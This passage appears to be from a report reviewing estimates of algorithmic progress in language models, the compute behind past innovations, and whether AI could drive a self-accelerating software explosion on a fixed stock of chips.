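The statistical method assumes that every company has equally good software on any given date, but some have much better methods and data than others. This can bias the estimate in either direction. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what one of Ho's papers estimated.

Both methods also rely on outside estimates of training compute, because many companies keep the actual figures secret, and on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making their models equally better at real work.

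### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. With updated data, the 95% range for the yearly gain is 1.5x to 64x. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The data also end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

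*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure closer to real work, the time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. To isolate the effect of compute, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in the same family use the same algorithms. Doubling the compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%.

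At that rate, a time horizon that doubles every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year. Dividing by the growth in training compute leaves about 3.5x a year for algorithms, with a 95% range of roughly 2x to 37x. The estimate includes post-training, but its figure for the effect of compute comes from only two model families.

In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many benchmarks into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their main method puts algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across model families. The estimate depends heavily on the method, since a different regression gives 20x and direct comparisons between models give about 10x. The results mostly reflect pretraining, because companies publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

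Ho's best guess in 2026 was about 10x a year for pretraining and post-training together, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. He based this judgement on the other estimates and admits it might change from one day to the next.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of performance, it fits a separate trend line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The median line shows a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gives 60-fold. After also considering other studies, the author expected about a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

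A commenter on the forum copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* asked whether a few unusual models had produced these results. The author replied that several levels without those models still showed improvements of 16x to 26x a year. The author agreed that the data lack many commercial models whose training compute is unknown, but thought this was more likely to make the estimate too low than too high.

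### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable new models. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute.

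Such comparisons count the small model's compute but not the compute used to train the large one. A company that has spent all its compute on the world's most capable model also cannot use distillation to make a better one with the same compute, because it has no better model to copy from. A software explosion needs frontier progress, because its AI systems have to surpass every existing model. Catch-up progress would still help by making each generation of AI researchers cheaper to run.

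Falling prices give some support to estimates near 3x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model with a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After limiting the data to open models, to remove the effects of competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it put algorithmic progress at about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this agrees well with the 2024 estimate from Ho and colleagues and with a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train them, so the two estimates only weakly confirm each other.

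### From yearly rates to shares

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the two rates multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide up the growth. The share from algorithms is

ln 3 ÷ ln 15 = 1.10 ÷ 2.71 = 41%

The table does the same for the other estimates.

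| Algorithmic progress per year | Estimate | Growth in effective compute if training compute grows 5x | Share from algorithms | Share if training compute grows 4x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Low end of Ho and colleagues' 2024 range | 7.5x | 20% | 23% |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 15x | 41% | 44% |
| 3.5x | Whitfill and colleagues | 17.5x | 44% | 47% |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 30x | 53% | 56% |
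| 10x | Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 50x | 59% | 62% |
| 16x | MIRI, median (catch-up) | 80x | 63% | 67% |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average (catch-up) | 300x | 72% | 75% |

The algorithmic share of progress varies much less than the rate of algorithmic progress. Increasing the rate from 3x to 10x a year raises the share from 41% to 59%. AI 2027 assumes that training compute provides about half of overall progress, which corresponds to an algorithmic rate of 5x a year, between the two estimates by Ho and colleagues. That is a reasonable middle value, but their range of 2x to 50x allows any share from 30% to 71%.

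The rest of the growth came partly from better chips and partly from companies spending far more on them. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a 2026 blog post by the MIT researcher Hans Gundlach, estimates that the price of a calculation fell roughly 11-fold between 2019 and 2024, or 1.6x a year. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year, cheaper calculation accounts for about 18% of the growth in effective compute. Larger budgets and longer training runs account for almost all of the growth that remains after algorithms and cheaper calculation.

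Training the largest version of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes about 10x of the saving to cheaper hardware, 3x to needing fewer calculations and roughly 2x to making better use of the chips. In this small-scale example, hardware contributed about as much as the other two factors combined, although he warns that the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

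### Which algorithms produced the gains

If algorithmic efficiency had risen 10x a year, it would have grown about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, at the end of 2024. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models are. Both are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and DeepSeek-V3 adds a modest number of refinements.

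In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by testing individual innovations. In experiments known as ablations, they trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87x, came from changing where the network rescales its internal signals. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) gave 1.67x. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function (which transforms signals between layers) gave 1.17x. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

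The gains were also smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate gains of four newer components gives an expected saving of 3.55x, but the measured saving was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed.

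Gundlach and colleagues also compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network language models commonly used before the transformer appeared in 2017. At this small scale, all the tested changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. They then included estimates from other studies: about 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76x. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000x for 2012 to 2023, about 290 times as much.

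### Gains that grow with scale

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. They measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, and subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The remaining, reducible loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute.

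The transformer improves faster than the LSTM as compute grows. To match a transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, more than doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, this advantage grew from 7.9x at a high loss to 29x at a lower one. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives about 77x.

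The other large gain came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan tested, but the older rule wastes more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching rules reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Their estimate assumes that developers followed each rule in its time, which they do not know for most models.

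They estimate these gains at the compute levels of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Saving in training compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Changing from LSTMs to transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The 22,000x figure from Ho and colleagues is 6.5 times the total that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Better data or many small innovations might explain the difference. Two changes whose benefits grow with compute produced 88% of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' total.

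In the revised version of the work, the frontier total of 3,360x over 11 years works out to 2.1x a year, and the small-scale total of 76x to about 1.5x a year. An earlier version had larger totals of about 21,400x at the frontier, or 2.5x a year, and 155x for models that use about 10^18 calculations, or 1.6x a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as 2.5x a year at the frontier, which is higher than the revised rate, and 1.5x at small scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms account for 32% of the growth in effective compute at 2.1x a year and 20% at 1.5x.

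The frontier figures are extrapolated from final experiments that took three days on eight graphics chips to 2023 training runs that used more than 10,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x, even with the small-scale results unchanged. Researchers have also done little scaling work on the LSTM, so more careful tuning might improve it.

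The tests directly support the claim that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, but how large it becomes at the frontier is much less certain. Newer research suggests that the scale effect may be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues allow for. They assumed a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain keeps rising with compute. The gain is 7x for runs of 10^22 calculations in one study and 20x for runs of only 10^20 in the other.

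### Why fixed compute would remove some of the gains

Suppose a company uses a mixture-of-experts transformer and never changes its methods, but increases its training compute 4.1-fold a year. According to Gundlach and colleagues, its efficiency compared with an LSTM would appear to rise by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, its efficiency would stay at 2x. The apparent progress would come entirely from using the same methods in larger training runs.

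If the company stopped increasing its training compute, the 63% would fall to zero. Without larger training runs, even a million AI researchers could not get the larger-scale benefits of a known method, so they would have to find new methods. A forecaster who mistook the 63% for the result of research would expect it to continue, and would expect AI researchers to speed it up.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula

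capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing while T stays at 100, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If T also rises to 1,000, capability reaches a million. In this model a software explosion on fixed chips is impossible once A exceeds T.

Real algorithms are not that rigid, and the effect of scale can also favour an explosion. Even if compute stayed fixed during an explosion, training runs would already be very large, so a new architecture that improves with scale would deliver its large-scale benefit as soon as researchers found it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that if the transformer had arrived in 2023 instead of 2017, it would have immediately cut the compute needed by a factor of several hundred. Forethought adds that such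 methods are easier to recognise at large scale, where even a poorly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. It concludes that past progress may be a bad guide to what researchers could find at scales nobody has explored yet.

That is possible, but the case for it is an argument from ignorance. Discoveries as important as the transformer have been rare, and we don't know whether there is another one to find at any given scale.

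Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have developed methods that benefit from scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Researchers have little reason to look for the best algorithm for a fixed amount of compute if next year's run will be several times larger. If AI researchers expected no more chips, they could concentrate on making small runs more productive, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

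### Progress at a fixed small scale

GPT-2 offers a partial test, because people have kept improving the training of similar models without making them larger. Cunningham and colleagues report, without giving a source, that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold since 2019. That is about 2.5x a year, as fast as the frontier rate in the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work and considerably faster than their 1.5x for small models.

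Gundlach studied a better-documented case, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024 and in which every record comes with its code and timings. Contestants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible, using the same training text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. Gundlach estimates that the number of calculations needed fell about 30-fold from the 2019 methods to the 2026 record, or 1.6x a year. Almost all of the time saved during the contest came from needing fewer calculations, while running them more efficiently made training only about 1.1x faster.

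Better data and better use of it add roughly another 10x. That brings the total to about 300x, or 2.2x a year, close to the yearly rate implied by the 700-fold figure. The data gain is much less certain because OpenAI never fully described how it trained GPT-2. Much of the gain may come from no longer training on the same text many times, and Gundlach thinks that higher-quality text alone would have added only 2x to 4x. He also measured the data gain on a single sentence-completion test, which the newer text may happen to suit.

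The speedrun shows that algorithms can keep improving for years at one small scale. It also suggests that the ablations missed some of the progress. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' method predicts a gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8x. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only for this contest or this size of model. But the improvements have worked about as well on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so they are not all specific to very small models.

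In Ho's example with more compute, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. He estimates the implied gain at 2x to 5x a year. These cases make it hard to believe that algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing. A rate of 1.5x to 2.5x a year seems more plausible, though the GPT-3 comparison allows for a faster rate.

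### Data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training, both of which may have become more important since 2023. Ho reports Beren Millidge's argument that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, as developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and synthetic examples of the tasks they want models to do. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the shift to reasoning models, which is mainly a change in post-training, improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using 10x more training compute would have.

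These gains help explain why AI kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute grew little. They also matter for a software explosion because AI can help produce data, including practice tasks for other AI systems. If most progress now comes from such work, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would slow progress less than the history of transformers suggests.

But data and post-training may depend on scale as well. Reinforcement learning teaches a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it works poorly on models too weak to succeed at all. Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably grow with compute, but knows of no clean measurement of this. The benefits of data filtering may shrink with compute. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering helps small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter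 at all. Nobody yet knows how much of the recent progress in data and post-training would have happened without larger models.

### What the shares imply for a fixed stock of chips

The share of past progress that came from algorithms gives a rough idea of how fast progress would be just after compute stopped growing. With a 41% share, progress would at first fall to about 41% of its previous speed, and AI would have to make algorithmic progress about 2.5 times as fast to restore the old pace. The required speedup would be 1.7 times with a 59% share and five times with a 20% share. AI 2027 gives its superhuman coder a multiplier of 5, so with a 20% share, automating all coding would only bring progress back to its old pace.

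The shares do not show whether progress would then accelerate. That depends on r. If research inputs have roughly tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then

r = ln(yearly gain in efficiency) ÷ ln 3

This gives an r of 0.4 for a gain of 1.5x a year, 0.7 for 2.1x, 1 for 3x and 2.1 for 10x. Past progress is therefore too uncertain to show whether r is above or below the threshold of 1, even before any reduction for a lack of experiment compute.

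Ho thinks replacing 3x with 10x should raise estimates of r several-fold, but by this formula it only about doubles them. He also thinks existing models attribute too much of the progress from larger training runs to research effort. On balance, he considers a software explosion less likely than he did before looking into the evidence. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%, near the lower end of Davidson's 10–40% for much the same outcome.

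Shares of past growth are also weak evidence about cause, because part of the algorithmic share may be due to having more chips for experiments each year. Even the speedrun does not settle this, because although its contestants work with eight chips and a small model, they can borrow any published method, including those that companies discovered with far more compute.

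## How much compute it took to discover better algorithms

The compute objection assumes that researchers need a lot of chips to test new ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining. Most of the older ones took very little, but the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the experiments behind the newest ones took more compute than training GPT-2.

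### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett listed the innovations that the developers of two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, reported using in those models and their predecessors. The list leaves out ideas that researchers often cite but that neither developer adopted. For each innovation, Barnett added up the calculations in all the training runs described in the original paper.

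The original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 calculations on one machine with eight graphics chips. Eight H100s running at 40% of their top speed could repeat that work in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers only had to test them briefly. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing one method for spreading a model over many chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

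The innovation that took the most compute to develop, training a model to predict several words at once, used 3.9 × 10^23 calculations in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, released the same year, took 26 to 130 times as much compute. But a few older innovations needed experiments near the frontier. The 2019 experiments on tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a model across several chips, used more than 30 times GPT-2's training compute.

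Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no training, the compute used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.86 to 3.38. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. Training runs for leading models grew faster, at four- to fivefold a year, so the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank by a factor of 1.6 to 2 each year relative to the largest training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the strict view that useful experiments must stay near frontier scale, although Barnett's figures leave out later tests at larger scale.

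### How many innovations a cap would have blocked

Barnett calculated that capping researchers at GPT-2's training compute, or at eight H100s, would have blocked only about half of the innovations, and concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Sorting the innovations by date gives a different impression. The table counts those whose experiments would have fitted under each cap.

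| Cap on total calculations | 2014–2021 (15 innovations) | 2022–2023 (13) | 2024 (8) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^21 (roughly GPT-2) | 13 | 8 | 0 | 21 |
| 10^22 | 14 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| 10^23 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 29 |
| 10^24 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 36 |

The GPT-2 cap would have blocked every innovation from 2024. The eight-H100 cap could be tested only on older innovations, because Barnett found hardware figures for just 23, none of them from 2024. Of those 23, 14 would have fitted under the cap.

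However, researchers may have used more compute than they needed. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek, which could test ideas on far more hardware than a university could. With less compute, researchers would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. The estimates could also be too low, because scientists rarely publish their failures and Barnett could not include innovations that companies like OpenAI kept secret. The catalogue also leaves out post-training.

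### Discovering a method and benefiting from it

A method can take little compute to discover and still need large training runs to be useful. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an innovation compute-dependent if it helps much more in large training runs than in small ones, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. The table compares the paper's estimates with Barnett's figures.

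| Innovation | Calculations used to develop it | Saving in training compute | Compute-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 20x to 50x | Yes |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order) | 1 × 10^20 | 1.7x | No |
| FlashAttention (better use of chip memory) | 6 × 10^20 | None, but 2x to 4x faster | No |
| Mixture of experts (DeepSeek's version) | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7x to 11x | Yes |

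Of these four, the transformer saved the most compute and took the least to develop. A small university group had enough chips to discover it, but only developers with large training runs could get the full benefit.

The savings are rough estimates. The 11x for mixture of experts is the ratio of chip-hours between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which also differ in other ways. Sanderson and colleagues tested some of the other methods on two small models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together gave a 3.5x gain in the smaller model but only 1.8x in the larger one, so even these gains depended on scale.

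Two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model less efficient, at 0.67x and 0.52x, and the larger one only slightly less efficient, at 0.93x and 0.96x. But the larger model's results contradict each other, because with both methods it reached a lower loss than without them, which by the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1x. Two model sizes are also too few to show which innovations depend on scale.

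### Why small experiments sometimes mislead

In a well-known case, small experiments led OpenAI to the wrong rule in 2020 for balancing model size and training data. Later researchers traced the error partly to details that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which corrected the rule, took about 10^23 calculations.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small experiments often fail because researchers don't tune them enough. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. About 8% of the combinations of settings the team tried came close to the best result in a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% in one with 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few combinations on a small model may therefore be measuring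 the effect of bad settings rather than the effect of the method.

They tried to predict the loss of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable pattern. A clear pattern appeared with 64 combinations, and the predictions became accurate with 256. The smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics chip, so 256 runs at that size take less than a day and a half on eight chips. This approach showed that larger models do better when the network rescales its signals before each layer instead of after it. The field had taken years to settle where the rescaling should go. Changes to this rescaling were among the more useful refinements in Gundlach and colleagues' tests on a small transformer.

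This is good news for an AI workforce with few chips, because tuning small models carefully takes patience but little compute. But the largest model Lourie and colleagues tested had 268 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has about 1,500 times as many. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate exact losses, and that research on data probably needs other techniques.

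### What developers spend on experiments

The experiments behind Barnett's 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 calculations in total. At the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, that much compute would cost about $2 million to $8 million. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute other than final training runs, at least 500 times as much.

That estimate is uncertain, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI would spend $3 billion on training compute in 2024, plus $1 billion a year for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch counted the research compute as $2 billion actually spent in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. It estimated that the largest final run, for GPT-4.5, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At the top of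 all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

The pattern is similar at smaller developers. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs is the highest of the three companies Denain and Wu studied, but it falls to about 12%, the same as Z.ai's, without the Hailuo video models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, 2026) measured compute instead of spending for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of the compute, up from about 50% in earlier projects that focused on pretraining. The ratio of development compute to final training compute therefore rose from about 1:1 to 4.6:1, whereas Whitfill and Wu had to assume that a similar ratio stayed constant.

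We don't know how much of OpenAI's $4.5 billion went to failed experiments, large-scale tests, secret innovations, post-training, synthetic data or unreleased models. This matters for a software explosion because AI researchers with better taste could save a lot of compute by choosing better experiments if most of the money went to failures, but much less if most of it went to checking that good ideas work at scale.

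The median innovation from 2024 took 1.2 × 10^23 calculations, and four more years of growth at Barnett's rate would bring that to about 5 × 10^24 in 2028. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, the leading company has about a million H100s for experiments in early 2027. At 40% of their top speed, they could do that many calculations in about three and a half hours. If research required only successful experiments, the company could produce roughly seven such innovations a day. If each success also requires a thousand times as much compute for failures and large-scale tests, it would produce two or three a year.

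### What the spending says about the value of experiments

Heavy spending on experiments shows that companies expect more experiments to help. If a company minimizes its research costs, compute's share of the research budget equals its weight in research. Ho and Whitfill used this relationship to estimate that weight. Cunningham and colleagues add that even if a company misjudges what it needs, its budget still shows what it believes it needs.

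OpenAI's 90% figure leaves out staff and data, so it does not measure that share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models, which leaves roughly two thirds for compute and other costs. A company racing its competitors may also pay for many experiments just to find an improvement slightly sooner.

Budget shares also can't show what would happen if AI supplied far more labour, because a company could have the same budget today whether or not labour substitutes easily for compute. Suppose compute has a weight of two thirds, so that 1% more labour speeds up research by about 0.33% today. With a hundred times the labour and the same chips, research would go 1.5 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and 16 times as fast if it is 2.

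### Developers with fewer chips

If experiment compute limits progress, developers with fewer chips should make fewer discoveries. DeepSeek is the best-known test. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on the better H100s for the largest Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. Sanderson and colleagues note that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. But DeepSeek also developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for the model, including a form of attention that takes less memory.

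DeepSeek found important improvements despite a shortage of chips, but more chips might still have helped. Four of its five innovations each took more than 8 × 10^22 calculations, more than most of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, so the company was short of chips only by the standards of the largest developers. Its chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

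In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected openly available models, including ones that run on a personal computer, to match any new frontier capability in less than a year.

But smaller developers would lag the leaders by a short time even with the same algorithms. Denain and Wu's figures imply that MiniMax and Z.ai spent 15 to 18 times less than OpenAI on final training runs. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, they would be about a year behind with equally good algorithms. They had the same or similar algorithms despite spending over 20 times less on R&D compute.

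Some of that probably came from copying. Smaller developers can read published research, hear rumours, study how leading models behave, or just learn that something is possible. They can also train on a leading model's output. Anthropic said MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese companies. Denain and Wu also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but they consider this weak evidence because the model could have picked it up from text on the web.

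If copying lets followers run fewer experiments, they should be able to put more of their R&D compute into final training runs. MiniMax appears to do so, but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's higher share depends on its video models. Three companies are too few to settle the question. These developers are also weak evidence about a software explosion, because the leading company in one would have nobody to copy.

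### A forecast in which only experiment compute matters

Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen to METR's time horizons if experiment compute were the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, the growth of the time horizon is

0.454 × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experiment compute)

with growth rates in logarithms. The first term inside the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and the second is algorithmic progress. With an r of about 0.95, from Ho and Whitfill, and both kinds of compute growing at the same rate, the time horizon grows at 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89 times that rate. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon, because a shortage of chips slows both training and research.

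They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. If the earlier trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with the slowdown this would happen in 2033. The slowdown would delay completing them 80% of the time by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The delay for completing week-long tasks half the time is two years, or seven if further increases in compute help less and less.

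Such a slowdown is plausible. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the world would have to build computing capacity faster for compute scaling to continue. Capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so Epoch thought building faster would require dramatic economic changes.

The assumption about research is the weak point. Whitfill and colleagues call it contestable and say that it rules out a software explosion from the start. Their tests on Llama and Qwen models support only the link between training compute and time horizons. Companies kept adding both experiments and researchers, so the historical trend can't be used to separate their effects. The older innovations that Barnett examined also count against the assumption. The experiments behind the transformer took so little compute that its discovery probably depended more on someone having the idea than on the supply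 of chips.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI trained each generation of GPT with about 100 times more compute than the last until GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast uses total R&D compute, so this doesn't contradict it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power, including what it used to serve customers, quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers in the calculation, halving compute growth slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They gave labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute, but swapping the weights would change the result by only a few percentage points. Leaving out AI labour matters more, because it could grow much faster than human staff.

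If the number of chips stopped growing, both terms in the formula would fall towards zero, and progress would slow down however many AI researchers the company had. A year-long takeoff on a fixed stock of chips is therefore impossible in this model, but only because the AI researchers' work has no effect in it.

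## Whether AI was speeding up its own development by 2026

By 2026, AI companies had some experience of using AI labour in research. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote most of the company's new code, and in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This was not yet an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development had a little over half the strength needed to start one.

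### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI speeds up progress while the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay the same. To test for this, they follow an improvement in algorithms once around the loop and multiply three quantities:

- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, or how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve
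- the response of research effort to capability, or how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable
- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency the company gains from doing more research

If the product is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, and progress accelerates. If the product is 0.5, the 1% leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. This still doubles the eventual gain from each human discovery, so AI can speed up research a lot without setting off an explosion.

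The return to research is r from the earlier estimates, but with a broader measure of input. This measure combines staff, experiment compute and the compute used to run AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending.

A shortage of chips mainly reduces how much research effort grows as capability improves, because better ideas bring little extra research if the company can't test them. It could also reduce how much capability improves as efficiency rises, since some algorithms help mainly in large training runs.

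The product can also fall as AI improves. Suppose two necessary steps each take half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that step, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of the work than others, so they think short "growth spurts" are likely, which would end when AI ran out of improvements in the parts it was good at.

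### How strong the loop was

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. Among existing models, doubling the training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, so they also use 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

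They set the return to research at 1. Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year according to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, and they assume that research inputs also tripled. The loop then sustains itself if

1 × (response of research effort to one ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

The response must therefore be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure, switching to the newer model would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

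To estimate the productivity gain from one point, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The product is (ln 4 ÷ 16) × 6.5, or 0.56. For the product to reach 1, the staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

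The fourfold gain is the weakest number in this calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to have no AI but have every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and going to meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely.

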